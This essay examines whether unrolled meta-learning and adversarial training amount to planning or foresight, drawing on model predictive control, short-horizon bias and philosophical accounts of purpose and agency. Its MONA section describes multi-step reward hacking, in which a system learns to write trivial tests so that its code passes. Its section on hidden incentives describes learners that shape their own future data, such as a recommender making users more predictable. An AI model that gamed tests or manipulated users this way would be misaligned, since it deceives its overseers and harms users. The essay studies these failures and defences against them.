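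The real-time iteration scheme of Diehl and colleagues solves the planning problem approximately, making a single Newton-type improvement to the planned actions for each new state. This improvement uses the curvature of the problem as well as its slope. The program does most of the calculation before the new measurement arrives, so it can respond almost immediately. It then drops the action it has just used and starts the next calculation from the remaining ones. Diehl and colleagues prove that if the first correction is small enough and the curvature is approximated well enough, each correction is at most a fixed fraction of the size of the one before. The planned actions therefore approach the exact solution while the controlled system is running, as long as no new disturbance occurs. They tested the scheme on a simulated kite that had to fly loops.

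The same paper discusses another shortcut, instantaneous control, which considers only one future time step. Diehl and colleagues call that approach greedy, but they don't call their own method greedy, because it covers the whole remaining horizon. The number of optimisation steps is separate from the length of the horizon, so one gradient step on a score ten updates ahead can take all ten updates into account, even though it doesn't find the best choice.

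But a gradient step is usually much weaker than a Newton step. In the disturbed example, a Newton step from the planned rate of 1 goes to 0.32, because the final loss is quadratic in the one remaining rate. The derivative at 1 is 2.25, so a gradient step with a step size of 0.1 lowers the rate only to 0.775. The final loss is then 0.59, better than 1.01 but worse than skipping the update.

Some control engineers do use gradient steps. In *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control*, Wagener, Cheng and colleagues (2019) describe a family of MPC programs that make one gradient-based improvement per time step, and show that several existing programs belong to it. They used such programs to drive a real test car aggressively around a track. *Integrating a one-dimensional convolutional neural network with nonlinear model predictive control* (2026) describes a program that controls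 slug flow, in which liquid and gas move through a pipe in alternating bursts. The program plans 40 steps ahead with a learned model but makes only three optimisation passes before each action.

Whether so few steps are enough depends on the problem. *Closed-Loop Finite-Time Analysis of Suboptimal Online Control* (2023) gives a number of gradient steps per action above which an MPC program is certain to stabilise a linear system with quadratic costs. Each step multiplies the distance to the best action sequence by at most (λ⁺ − λ⁻)/(λ⁺ + λ⁻), where λ⁺ and λ⁻ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the planning problem. If the largest is ten times the smallest, the factor is 9/11, so it takes 12 steps to be sure of cutting the distance by 90%.

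Rawlings and colleagues show that a program can also stabilise a plant without finding a nearly optimal sequence of actions. It can take the previous sequence, drop the first action and add a suitable one at the end. The new sequence only has to cost no more than this adjusted one. The proof requires a terminal cost that some available action can always reduce by at least the cost of the step. Unrolled adversarial training has no such terminal cost, so the guarantee doesn't carry over. Incomplete optimisation therefore doesn't rule out a resemblance to MPC, but the resemblance doesn't justify expecting the training to be stable.

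Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky (2019), in *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, analyse the plant and the optimiser as a single coupled system, because each keeps changing while the other responds. This description also fits adversarial training well, since the generator's weights are both the current solution to the planning problem and what the real discriminator is responding to.

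### What stands in for the rest of training

In most unrolled methods, the meta-objective is an ordinary loss at the end of the horizon. If training continues, that loss is doing the job of a terminal cost, and it may do it badly. The two-weight example is simple enough to show what a good terminal cost would look like. With one further update to come, the lowest loss that can be reached from x and y is

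V(x, y) = 405x²y² / (1000x² + y²)

Suppose a program looks only one update ahead but uses V as its score. At the greedy first rate of 0.1009, the derivative is about +60, the same as the metagradient through both updates. V is zero whenever x or y is zero, so a first rate of 0.1 is now among the best choices. A short horizon doesn't have to lead to shortsighted choices if the score accounts for what comes later.

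V is rarely available for a neural network. Bootstrapped meta-learning gets information from beyond the horizon in another way. It trains the network for some updates past the horizon and treats the result as a fixed target. The outer loop then changes the meta-parameters so that the network at the horizon comes closer to the target. The derivative does not pass through the extra updates.

A terminal cost and a target both make a short calculation depend on later training. A terminal cost assigns a value to every state the simulation might end in, while a target only favours states close to one network. That network comes from the current way of training, so it may not be a good target.

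The result depends on how the program measures closeness to the target. In the two-weight example, let the horizon be one update and the target be the state after two greedy updates, x = y = 0.0736. If the score is the straight-line distance to the target, the derivative with respect to the first rate is zero, because the second greedy step is at right angles to the first, so the outer loop leaves the rate unchanged. If the score is half the squared distance, with x counting ten times as much as y, as in the loss, the derivative is +7.4 and the outer loop correctly lowers the rate. This is why it can be better to compare networks by their outputs than by their raw weights.

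### The argument from consistency

*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, by Amos, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, treats MPC as a kind of planning and uses "differentiable planning" for earlier work that improves a sequence of actions by unrolled gradient descent. Boedecker and Diehl's 2021 lecture slides, *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, define planning as extracting a policy from a model. If MPC is planning, as this usage implies, and unrolled adversarial training has every feature that makes MPC planning, then unrolled adversarial training is planning too.

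Both methods can stop well short of the best solution, and both leave their own later replanning out of the simulation, so neither trait distinguishes them. Whether the controlled system is physical or software doesn't distinguish them either, since Wagener and colleagues ran their MPC programs on a simulated cart and pole as well as on a car.

The fixed generator is a more serious difference. It does not matter under Sutton and Barto's broad definition, because the program still uses a model to improve a choice. But MPC fits the definition in *Plans, Planning, and Intention* better, because it also simulates later decisions. With a modest extension, the program would do this too. It could choose a separate generator change for each simulated update, apply only the first, and then recalculate. It could handle learning rates the same way, choosing the next ten from the current weights but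 using only the first.

One could also doubt that MPC itself involves foresight. Rawlings and colleagues say that calculating actions during operation does not essentially distinguish MPC from conventional control, because an engineer could in principle work out the action for every state in advance. In their example, where the state s is a single number, the action is −0.6s, limited to between −1 and 1. A circuit that followed this rule would behave exactly like the MPC program without predicting anything.

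The minimal test for foresight discussed earlier separates the MPC program from the circuit. If someone changes the model so that each action moves the state twice as far, the MPC program's first action from s = 1 changes from −0.6 to about −0.41, while the circuit's action stays at −0.6. So the MPC program's action depends on a prediction. A sceptic can accept this and still think foresight takes more than arithmetic on a predicted outcome, perhaps some understanding of the outcome or some stake in it. That is a reasonable position, but it counts equally against unrolled training, which passes the minimal test in the same way.

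A critic who calls MPC planning therefore cannot consistently dismiss the most similar unrolled methods as mere calculus without naming a difference that matters, such as the missing sequence of decisions. This argument does not settle whether to accept both as planning or reject both, and it does not cover methods that lack the control loop. The case for calling a tuned schedule planning has to rest on a comparison with planners that work out a complete path in advance, as many robots' planners do. A single fixed learning rate has little in common with either MPC or those planners.

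## The argument that the foresight belongs to the engineers

Someone can accept that unrolled training is planning and still deny that the training process does the planning. On this view, the engineers look ahead and the process is only their instrument, as a telescope is an astronomer's. The argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers choose the meta-objective, the horizon and what the outer loop may vary.
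2. The training process can't question or extend these choices.
3. Foresight belongs to whatever decides which future matters and how far ahead to look.
4. Therefore, the foresight in unrolled training belongs to the engineers.

The first premise is true of all the methods described so far. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, used metagradients to improve some models and to damage another. The calculation works equally well in either direction, so the choice was entirely theirs. The choice of horizon can matter as much as the choice of score, and experiments with short horizons give the second premise a good deal of support.

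### Why a short horizon favours small steps

Suppose that training in the two-weight valley, with curvature 10 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction, starts at x = 0 and y = 1. Without noise, the greedy learning rate is 1, which brings y to zero in one update. But practical training estimates the slope from a random batch of data. If the estimated slope in the x direction has a random error with mean zero and variance 1, an update at rate a pushes x away from zero, and the expected loss after one update is

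½[10a² + (1 − a)²]

This is lowest at a = 1/11, or about 0.091. The table compares two greedy updates with the best pair of rates for a horizon of two, starting from a loss of 0.5.

| Learning rates | Expected loss after first update | Expected loss after second update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.091, then 0.087 (greedy) | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| 1, then 0.099 | 5 | 0.050 |

The greedy rates are small because noise in the steep direction raises the loss immediately, while progress in the shallow direction lowers it only a little. The better pair of rates starts with a larger step that removes the error in y but adds a large random error in x, leaving the loss ten times as high as it would be with no update. The second, smaller step then removes most of the error in x.

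Wu and colleagues call this preference for small steps short-horizon bias, and they show that it takes both noise and uneven curvature to produce it. Without noise, as noted earlier, greedy choices of learning rate and momentum are as good as any schedule. They also proved that greedy learning rates are optimal for plain gradient descent with noise if the curvature and the noise are the same in every direction. The best rate is then

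a = A / (h(A + σ²))

where h is the curvature, A is the expected squared distance from the minimum in each direction, and σ² is the variance in where the minimum appears to be from one batch to the next. Far from the minimum, the rate is close to 1/h, which would reach the minimum in one step if there were no noise. Closer in, the rate falls. No direction has to wait for another, so an engineer who chose a horizon of one would lose nothing.

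Wu and colleagues then tested a greedy schedule on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 dimensions and very uneven curvature. After 250 updates, the expected loss was 63.86 with the greedy schedule, 42.19 with the best fixed learning rate and momentum, and 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the loss at the 250th update. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 updates, making hardly any progress in the steepest directions, before lowering it. The greedy schedule lowered its rate almost immediately and was left with large errors in the shallow directions.

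The effect was also large in a real network, a small classifier of handwritten digits. The learning rate at update t followed the formula

a(t) = a(0) / (1 + t/5000)^b

and the outer loop tuned the starting rate a(0) and the exponent b, which controls how quickly the rate falls. A horizon of 100 updates led to an exponent more than 100 times larger than a horizon of 20,000 did. When Wu and colleagues trained the network for 20,000 updates with each schedule, the one tuned for 100 updates was ahead early on but ended with a training loss over 1,000 times higher. The gap in classification errors was less drastic, though the network was still badly undertrained.

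The outer loop worked as intended, but its score covered only 100 updates and so did not measure what happens at update 20,000. Wu and colleagues gave the outer loop far more computing time than would be practical, so that it would improve this score as much as possible. In some early trials, a less thorough outer loop got stuck at settings that happened to work well, so a better optimiser would have made the training worse.

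They also adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training by simulating the next five updates. The learning rates soon became tiny, and training became very slow. When all five simulated updates used the same batch, which removed the random differences between batches, the rates instead became so large that training was unstable. In both cases, people had to find the problem by comparing the results with those from a rate they had tuned by hand.

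However, the same experiments make it harder to credit the engineers with the foresight. Researchers at the time typically used a horizon of around 100 updates because longer ones took too much computation, and they hoped that the resulting settings would also suit much longer runs. That hope was a prediction about the consequences of choosing a short horizon, and it was wrong. The program's calculation of what would happen over 100 updates was sound, but the people did badly at the separate task of deciding how far ahead to look.

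### Cutting a long run into segments

When differentiating through a whole run is impractical, an engineer can use truncation, which divides the run into segments, as in the data weighting method. Truncation is still subject to short-horizon bias, even though the segments cover the entire run, because the derivative for each segment leaves out that segment's effects on later ones.

In the noisy valley, truncation can move the learning rate in the wrong direction. Suppose both updates use the same learning rate, currently 0.1, and the score is the sum of the expected losses after the two updates. If each update is its own segment, the derivatives are 0.100 and 0.271. Their sum is positive, so the outer loop lowers the rate. But the true derivative is −0.358, so the rate should go up. The truncated sum omits the benefit of starting the second update with a smaller y. If the outer loop kept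 following the truncated sum, it would settle at a rate of about 0.088, while the best rate is about 0.109.

In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) found the same reversal in a neural network. They trained a small classifier of handwritten digits for 10,000 updates with Adam, a widely used update rule, and let an outer loop tune its learning rate. The rate started at 0.001, close to the best value. With segments of 1,000 updates or more, the outer loop raised the rate and the loss improved. With very short segments, it lowered the rate and the loss got worse, because the summed derivatives from short segments were anti-correlated with the true derivative.

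Engineers can't always solve this by choosing a longer horizon. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained another small network for only 40 updates, using learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and keeping every source of randomness fixed. The runs began alike but ended with drastically different networks, so an exact derivative is of little use here too.

They smoothed out the sudden jumps by scoring the average result over many slightly altered versions of the meta-parameters. This let them train a learned optimiser, a small network that replaces a hand-written update rule, over runs of 10,000 updates. It was faster than well-tuned standard rules on the type of image classifier it was trained for. So the engineers choose the horizon, but memory, computing time and the behaviour of the training run all limit their choice.

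The data weighting experiments of Driss and colleagues support the same conclusion. The researchers usually differentiate through 5–10% of a run at a time, and their results got significantly worse as the segments shrank towards a single update. With single-update segments, the method is much like several earlier ones that estimate an example's value from its effect over the next few updates. In one comparison, once their method had completed four runs, no alternative they tested reached a lower loss with less computing. The alternatives included differentiating through single updates and several ways of scoring examples individually.

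### Knowing the goal without knowing the answer

The results so far support the claim that the process depends on a horizon set from outside. The third premise goes further and attributes the foresight to whoever set that horizon. One reason to doubt this is that engineers usually know what kind of result they want but not which settings will produce it. No one could have written down in advance the schedule that Maclaurin and colleagues obtained, with its large early steps in the top layer of the network.

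The gap in knowledge is especially wide in data weighting. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues learned a separate weight for each of 155,577 comparisons between two answers, to avoid relying on people's judgements of data quality, which can be unreliable. In another experiment, they mixed in comparisons that the data's publisher had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The outer loop reduced the weights on these comparisons based only on how each one affected performance on a clean target set.

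A further experiment separates choosing a goal from finding a way to reach it. A reward model can compare two answers, but it can also rank language models by the average score it gives their answers. Driss and colleagues wanted this ranking to match the one based on people's votes. They measured the match with Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

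Ranks change in sudden jumps, so they have no useful derivative. Driss and colleagues therefore replaced the rank of model i with a smooth approximation,

1 + sum over the other models j of S((u(j) − u(i))/τ)

where u is a model's average score and S rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A model that clearly scores higher than i adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one that clearly scores lower adds almost nothing. The positive number τ sets how gradual the change is. They then used this smooth ranking score in two ways, either as the loss that ordinary training reduces or as the meta-objective for choosing the data weights.

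| Loss in ordinary training | Score used to choose data weights | Spearman correlation | Average error in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | None, all weights equal | 0.541 | 7.91 |
| Pairwise preferences | Pairwise preferences | 0.565 | 7.67 |
| Ranking | None, all weights equal | 0.325 | 9.05 |
| Pairwise preferences | Ranking | 0.625 | 7.31 |

Training the model directly for the ranking gave the worst ranking, and the best came from training it on pairwise preferences with data weights chosen for the ranking. On nine other splits of the data, the median correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights chosen for pairwise preferences, and 0.95 with weights chosen for the ranking.

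Driss and colleagues suggest that the ranking score is a weak guide for individual updates but works well for choosing between whole courses of training. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of looking ahead, because direct training applied the ranking score to the training data, while the weights were tuned on separate target data. Still, the engineers had the same goal in both cases, and in one of them ordinary training with that goal made the ranking much worse, so knowing the goal was not enough for them to know how to reach it.

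### Making predictions and being built by a predictor

Engineers leave gaps between the sections of a bridge because they expect the metal to expand in summer. The gaps prepare the bridge for the heat, but the bridge doesn't predict it, so all the foresight belongs to the engineers. According to this argument, the same is true of unrolled training.

Unlike a bridge, a program for unrolled training computes predictions as it runs, and the engineers don't know the results beforehand. Metz and Poole's team chose to simulate ten discriminator updates, but they had not worked out how the discriminator would respond to a given change in the generator. The code calculated that at every generator update. A different simulated response would have led to a different change to the generator, without any new decision by the engineers.

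The final run on a tuned schedule is closer to the bridge. It follows fixed learning rates and predicts nothing about its own later updates, but an outer loop chose those rates by running and differentiating earlier training, so a program did part of the design. Online hypergradient descent is different because the only prediction behind it was its designers' expectation that the rule would usually work. An observer who looks only at performance could easily confuse these cases, since all of them can produce well-chosen learning rates.

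An everyday example counts more directly against the third premise. A shipping company tells a navigator which port to reach and supplies a weather forecast for the next three days. The navigator can't change the port or get a longer forecast. If the navigator turns south to avoid a storm, most people would call that foresight, even though the company decided what outcome to aim for and how far ahead to look.

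A defender of the premise could reply that the navigator understands the purpose of the trip and could refuse to make it. That is true, but it concerns control over the goal. The navigator would show the same foresight about the storm if refusing were impossible. One could define foresight to include choosing the goal, but then the argument would only restate its first premise. If foresight means using a prediction of later consequences to guide a present choice, the third premise is false.

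### Programs that change their own horizon

The second premise also needs qualifying. None of the methods described so far evaluates its own meta-objective, but a program could adjust its horizon. It might tune one schedule for each horizon of 10, 100 and 1,000 updates, fully train a network with each schedule, and keep the horizon that worked best. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues observe that short segments are often good enough early in the outer loop, so a program could also start with short segments and lengthen them later.

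A method that takes less computation would be to compare the derivatives for two horizons and extend the shorter one whenever they have opposite signs. In the noisy valley at a shared rate of 0.1, the derivative of the loss is 0.100 after one update but −0.458 after two. The program could detect from the opposite signs that one update isn't far enough, but not whether two are.

Each of these programs still relies on a fixed criterion, such as the loss at the end of a full run or agreement between two derivatives. A further program could adjust that criterion, but only by using another criterion. A supporter of the argument can therefore say that any chain of programs ends in a criterion that a person wrote.

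People also rely on standards when they revise a horizon. Wu and colleagues judged a horizon of 100 updates too short because it led to a high loss after 20,000, and they cared about that loss because they wanted a well-trained network. People can also drop the project, decide that accuracy matters less than cost, or discover that the loss was a poor measure of what they wanted. This gives them more control over the goals, but it doesn't change who works out the consequences once the goals are fixed.

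### Purposes that come from someone else

The argument goes back to early work on feedback. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. They argued that not all machines are purposeful in this sense. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement isn't directed towards any final state. People can use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is "intrinsically purposeful" because it uses signals from the target to correct its course.

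In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow distinguished prediction from purpose. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating where it will go, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. They called the cat's prediction first-order because it involves only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower has to anticipate the paths of both the stone and the target. They found both predictive and non-predictive examples among machines.

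In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) attacked this account. He noted that its definition of behaviour was so broad that an object standing still while others moved around it would be behaving. His more serious objection was that it is difficult to identify a lifeless object's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. One could describe the torpedo's final condition as hitting a ship, reaching the source of a noise or blowing itself up. The obvious reason to choose the ship is that people built the torpedo to sink ships.

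Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that there was little in their earlier paper to which Taylor "does not emphatically object". They gave an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism were steering instead of a person. Taylor answered by explaining purpose in terms of desire and belief. He used both words so broadly that a man whose chair collapses can be said to have believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it.

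The car example is more convincing about prediction than about purpose. Whoever or whatever steers the car has to predict where the man will run, but that doesn't tell us whether a steering mechanism wants anything. Taylor's question about desire is relevant to whether a training process has goals, but the process can predict without having desires.

His objection about identifying the goal is also weaker for unrolled training than for a torpedo. The meta-objective, which is the quantity the metagradient reduces, is written in the code, so anyone can identify it without asking what the engineers had in mind. It can also conflict with the engineers' purpose. In the digit experiment, the researchers wanted a network that would do well after 20,000 updates, but one version of their code minimized the loss measured after 100. The resulting short-horizon bias would not have occurred if the process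 had simply inherited the engineers' purpose.

Even if people supply every purpose in a training run, it doesn't follow that they supply the foresight. People get many of their own purposes from elsewhere. Evolution gave them hunger and an interest in their children's survival, and their upbringing gave them many of their ambitions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) to argue against a strict division between original purposes, which people supposedly have, and derived purposes, which machines get from their makers.

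Dennett imagined someone who wants to be frozen until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with situations its builder could never have foreseen. On the strict view, all its purposes are still the builder's. But Dennett argued that natural selection shaped people as a means of preserving their genes, so by the same reasoning people's purposes are derived too.

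The comparison with evolution is flawed in an important way, because evolution doesn't foresee anything. When a person saves food for the winter, the foresight can't be credited to evolution instead. Engineers do foresee some of what their programs will do, so the foresight could be credited to them. Upbringing is a better comparison, because parents have foresight too, and their child can have foresight about something different. Parents who teach a child to save money predict that the habit will be useful. If the child grows up, expects to lose a job and puts money aside, the parents' foresight helps to explain the saving, but the prediction about the job is the child's own.

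### When the overseer supplies the foresight

In some training methods, people do supply the predictions. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, combines "myopic optimization" with "non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow from it, including much later ones. MONA optimises each action only for its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later.

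Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system learns a sequence of actions that earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. They tested it in environments that included software development, loan applications and simple grid worlds.

Suppose a program writes tests and then code, and earns a reward of 1 if the code passes. The code passes 60% of the time with demanding tests and always passes with trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because it passes the later reward back to the choice of tests. MONA gives that choice no credit for the later pass. If the overseer scores demanding tests 0.8 and trivial tests 0.1, training favours the demanding ones.

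The overseer makes the prediction, whether or not it is right about the value of the tests. If the overseer mistakenly gave the trivial tests 0.9, short-sighted optimisation would have no later result to correct the mistake. The overseer's approval is similar to a terminal cost in MPC, since both let a short calculation account for later events.

In unrolled training, the program calculates the later consequences, whereas MONA relies on an overseer to estimate them in advance. Engineers choose the goal and horizon in both approaches, so if that choice were enough to make all the foresight theirs, the two approaches wouldn't differ in this respect. But they do, and that difference is the reason for using MONA. A system that optimises over many steps can find a high-reward sequence of actions that no one anticipated, and MONA is meant to remove the incentive to learn sequences whose value the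 overseer can't see.

### Dividing up the work

The question "whose foresight is it?" combines three questions: who sets the goal, who decides how far ahead to look, and who works out the consequences of a choice. The answer can be different for each.

| Case | Sets the end | Sets the horizon | Works out the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in a bridge | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers |
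| Unrolled adversarial training | Engineers | Engineers | The program, before each generator update |
| Data weighting | Engineers, through the target data and score | Engineers, through the length of the segments | The program, after each segment, for use in later ones |
| Final run on a tuned schedule | Engineers | Engineers | The outer loop, before the run |
| MONA | Engineers and the overseer | Engineers for the optimiser, the overseer for the approval | Mainly the overseer |

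Engineers and the program can also share the work within a single column. In data weighting, engineers predict that a curated target set will lead to a better model, and the program calculates how each training example affects performance on that set. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes a similar division in a toilet tank, where a person sets the water level by adjusting a float, and the float and valve refill the tank to that level after every flush. Unlike unrolled training, the tank needs no prediction to do its part.

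The argument for the engineers may appeal to people partly because they worry about who is responsible. If a 100-update horizon ruins an expensive training run, it would be absurd to blame the outer loop. But engineers can be responsible without having done the calculation themselves. A company that orders a navigator to arrive by Friday is responsible for the order, even though the navigator worked out the route. Engineers are likewise responsible for using a program whose results they could not predict in detail, and the less they can predict, the more reason they have to test the results before relying on them.

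## What this means for calling a training process goal-pursuing

A program can work out consequences for a goal that engineers set, but whether it also pursues that goal is a separate question. In the broadest sense, a process pursues a goal if it acts or changes in a particular way because doing so contributes to some outcome. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed more precise tests, which can give different results for different parts of the same training run.

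### Choosing the candidate

"Training process" can refer to the inner loop, which changes the weights, or to the outer loop, which changes the meta-parameters. It can also refer to both loops, with or without the engineers, who can also change the score, the horizon and the code. Whether the trained network pursues goals is a separate question, because either the network or its training process may have goals that the other lacks.

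Whether a training process counts as pursuing a goal can depend on which candidate is chosen. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a horizon of 100 updates led to badly undertrained networks, and neither loop responded to the problem. The researchers noticed it, so only the candidate that includes them responded to the goal of a well-trained network. The outer loop responded to a different goal, a low loss after 100 updates.

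### Outputs that affect later inputs

Computer scientists routinely use the word "agent" for programs trained by reinforcement learning, but rarely for image classifiers. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) defends this usage. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs. But when a program learns to play a video game, each move affects what appears on the screen next. Because the learning method takes advantage of this, the program can learn a move that scores nothing at the time but leads to a position where it can score highly. When AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, classified an image, its answer had no effect on which image came next.

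Butlin therefore sets two conditions for agency. The system must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. That process must also use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. He treats having a goal as equivalent to being an agent. A heart can perform its function well or badly, but it isn't an agent, so it has no goal.

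One could argue that ordinary training meets these conditions if its updates count as outputs and its gradients as inputs, but gradient descent makes no use of the effect its updates have on later gradients. In the two-weight example, the greedy first update changes the gradient from (10, 1) to about (−0.09, 0.90). Gradient descent then calculates the next update from the new gradient, using a formula that does not improve as the weights do. Similarly, Butlin points out that even if AlexNet's answers had affected later images, its learning method would not have taken this effect into account.

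In unrolled training, the metagradient depends on how each update affects the gradients that follow. This is because the backward pass multiplies by I − aH at every update, where the matrix H describes how a small change in the weights changes the gradient.

Whether the outer loop also learns depends on how the training is set up. In unrolled adversarial training, a fixed rule uses each simulation to update the generator, and programmers wrote the code that predicts the discriminator's updates. Butlin denies that planning with a model supplied by programmers is enough for agency, because it involves no learning. The discriminator's current weights do come from training, but they are the simulation's starting state, not its model of how that state will change.

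Restarted runs come closer to meeting Butlin's conditions, because each run is an episode and the schedule improves from one episode to the next. However, a schedule responds only to the update number, so it hardly selects its outputs in response to inputs. A better candidate is the learned optimiser that Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained over runs of 10,000 updates. It receives gradients and produces updates, and it was shaped by how well its updates worked over many steps, so it seems to meet both conditions. Having software as its environment doesn't seem to disqualify it, since a video game is also software.

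The requirement to learn the model is the most debatable part of this account. Butlin counts R-Max as an agent. This program records in tables what tends to follow each action, then searches a fixed number of steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence. If a programmer typed the same tables into a second copy, it would search in the same way and choose the same actions, but on this account it would not be an agent. Butlin accepts consequences of this kind. He also denies agency to a network that has only learned, from examples of correct answers, to imitate an agent, because he thinks a system's history matters as well as its present behaviour. He objects that accounts based on reasoning in the moment have trouble separating AlexNet from the game-playing program, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. That objection has less force in the case of the second copy of R-Max, because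 it searches just as far ahead as the first.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach, proposing that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. If running a supplied model counts as making one, unrolled training and the second copy of R-Max both have this property, while ordinary training does not.

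Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that reinforcement learners that use models to search ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by Dung, explains that this is because such systems represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control, in which a system works out the expected value of its possible actions from the outcomes they would lead to. In his own account, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, though he leaves open whether something simpler would also be enough.

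Unrolled adversarial training searches ahead, but it doesn't learn the model it uses to do so, so Butlin's later claim doesn't cover it. Robots that plan with learned world models are better examples of what Butlin describes. None of these systems reflects on whether its score is worth improving, so they don't meet Dung's stricter standard.

### Changing what an update does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse chooses between two squares and goes right because the cheese is there 90% of the time. If someone moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, and the mouse had the chance to find out, it would go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the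 pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. They say the same of reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but a policy that has stopped learning would generally not adapt. Butlin disagrees and counts such frozen policies as agents because their outputs result from the right kind of learning.

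The training equivalent of the altered heater is a fault that makes the program add each step to the weights instead of subtracting it. In the two-weight example, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would then move x from 1 to 2 and y from 1 to 1.1, raising the loss from 5.5 to 20.6, and it would continue the same way at every update. Online hypergradient descent would respond by raising the learning rate, because the two gradients, (10, 1) and (20, 1.1), point almost the same way, and this would make the loss grow even faster.

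An outer loop that restarts the run and differentiates through the faulty code would lower the learning rate instead. With a horizon of one update, it would settle at −0.1009, where the minus sign cancels the fault. So unlike the inner loop, the outer loop adapts to a change in what updates do, provided the engineers allow negative rates.

In unrolled adversarial training, the fault might affect the discriminator's real updates but not the simulated ones. The outer loop would then carry on as before, as would any planner whose supplied model had become wrong. This doesn't settle the matter, because Kenton and colleagues ask what a system would do if it could become aware of the change. One can tell a person that the heater now cools the room, just as an engineer can correct a planner's model and let the program work out a new plan. The thermostat's designers would have to work out the new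 rule themselves and build it in, so they would be redesigning the thermostat. A process adapts when people supply only the information about the change and the process works out the response.

A planner with a supplied model passes Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test but fails Butlin's test. The results differ because Butlin asks where a system's ability to respond came from, while Kenton and colleagues ask whether its response would change.

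The method also separates ends from means. Kenton and colleagues imagine cutting the link between the mouse's position and its chance of finding cheese. The mouse would then stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. The same test works on an outer loop that tunes two learning rates to minimize the loss after the second update. If the second update started from saved weights instead of the result of the first, the metagradient for the first rate would be zero, whatever the first update did. A low loss after the first update is therefore not an end for this outer loop, though it is for a greedy method, which chooses the first rate to minimize that loss.

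The method can also find more than one agent in a single program. In an actor-critic design, an actor chooses actions using a critic's predictions of the reward for each action. Kenton and colleagues find two agents here: the critic, whose goal is accurate prediction, and the actor, whose goal is choosing actions with high predicted reward. In a less detailed model of the same program, they find one agent, whose goal is the reward itself. Someone who modelled only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the program isn't trying to influence the reward.

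If a critic that reduces its prediction errors is an agent, then so is ordinary classifier training when the network's answers count as the actions, because a different scoring rule would have produced a network with different answers. If the updates count as the actions instead, ordinary training does not qualify as an agent, as the faulty program shows.

### An outer loop that changed the behaviour

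The actor-critic example suggests that examining one component can mislead us about the whole. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports experimental evidence of this in programs with two loops. The paper studies learners that affect their own future data. For example, a news service that predicts which articles people will click on can become more accurate by learning its users' tastes, but also by making the users more predictable. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it more often than chance, even with enough capacity and training.

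In one test, a learner repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the reward in the present round by ½ and raises the reward in the next by 1. A learner that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the inner loop to count only the immediate reward, because they wanted a short-sighted learner that would defect.

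The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and scores them after every T inner steps. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and makes random changes to the learning rates. Without the outer loop, the learners almost never acted on the incentive to cooperate. With it, they often cooperated, especially in large populations and when T was small. The researchers had not changed the rewards or told the inner loop to consider later rounds.

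The inner loop favours defection because it compares the immediate rewards of the two moves. The outer loop compares whole learners, whose current rewards depend partly on what they did before. A learner that starts to defect gets ½ once and then −½ for as long as it continues, so steady cooperators soon overtake it and the outer loop copies them.

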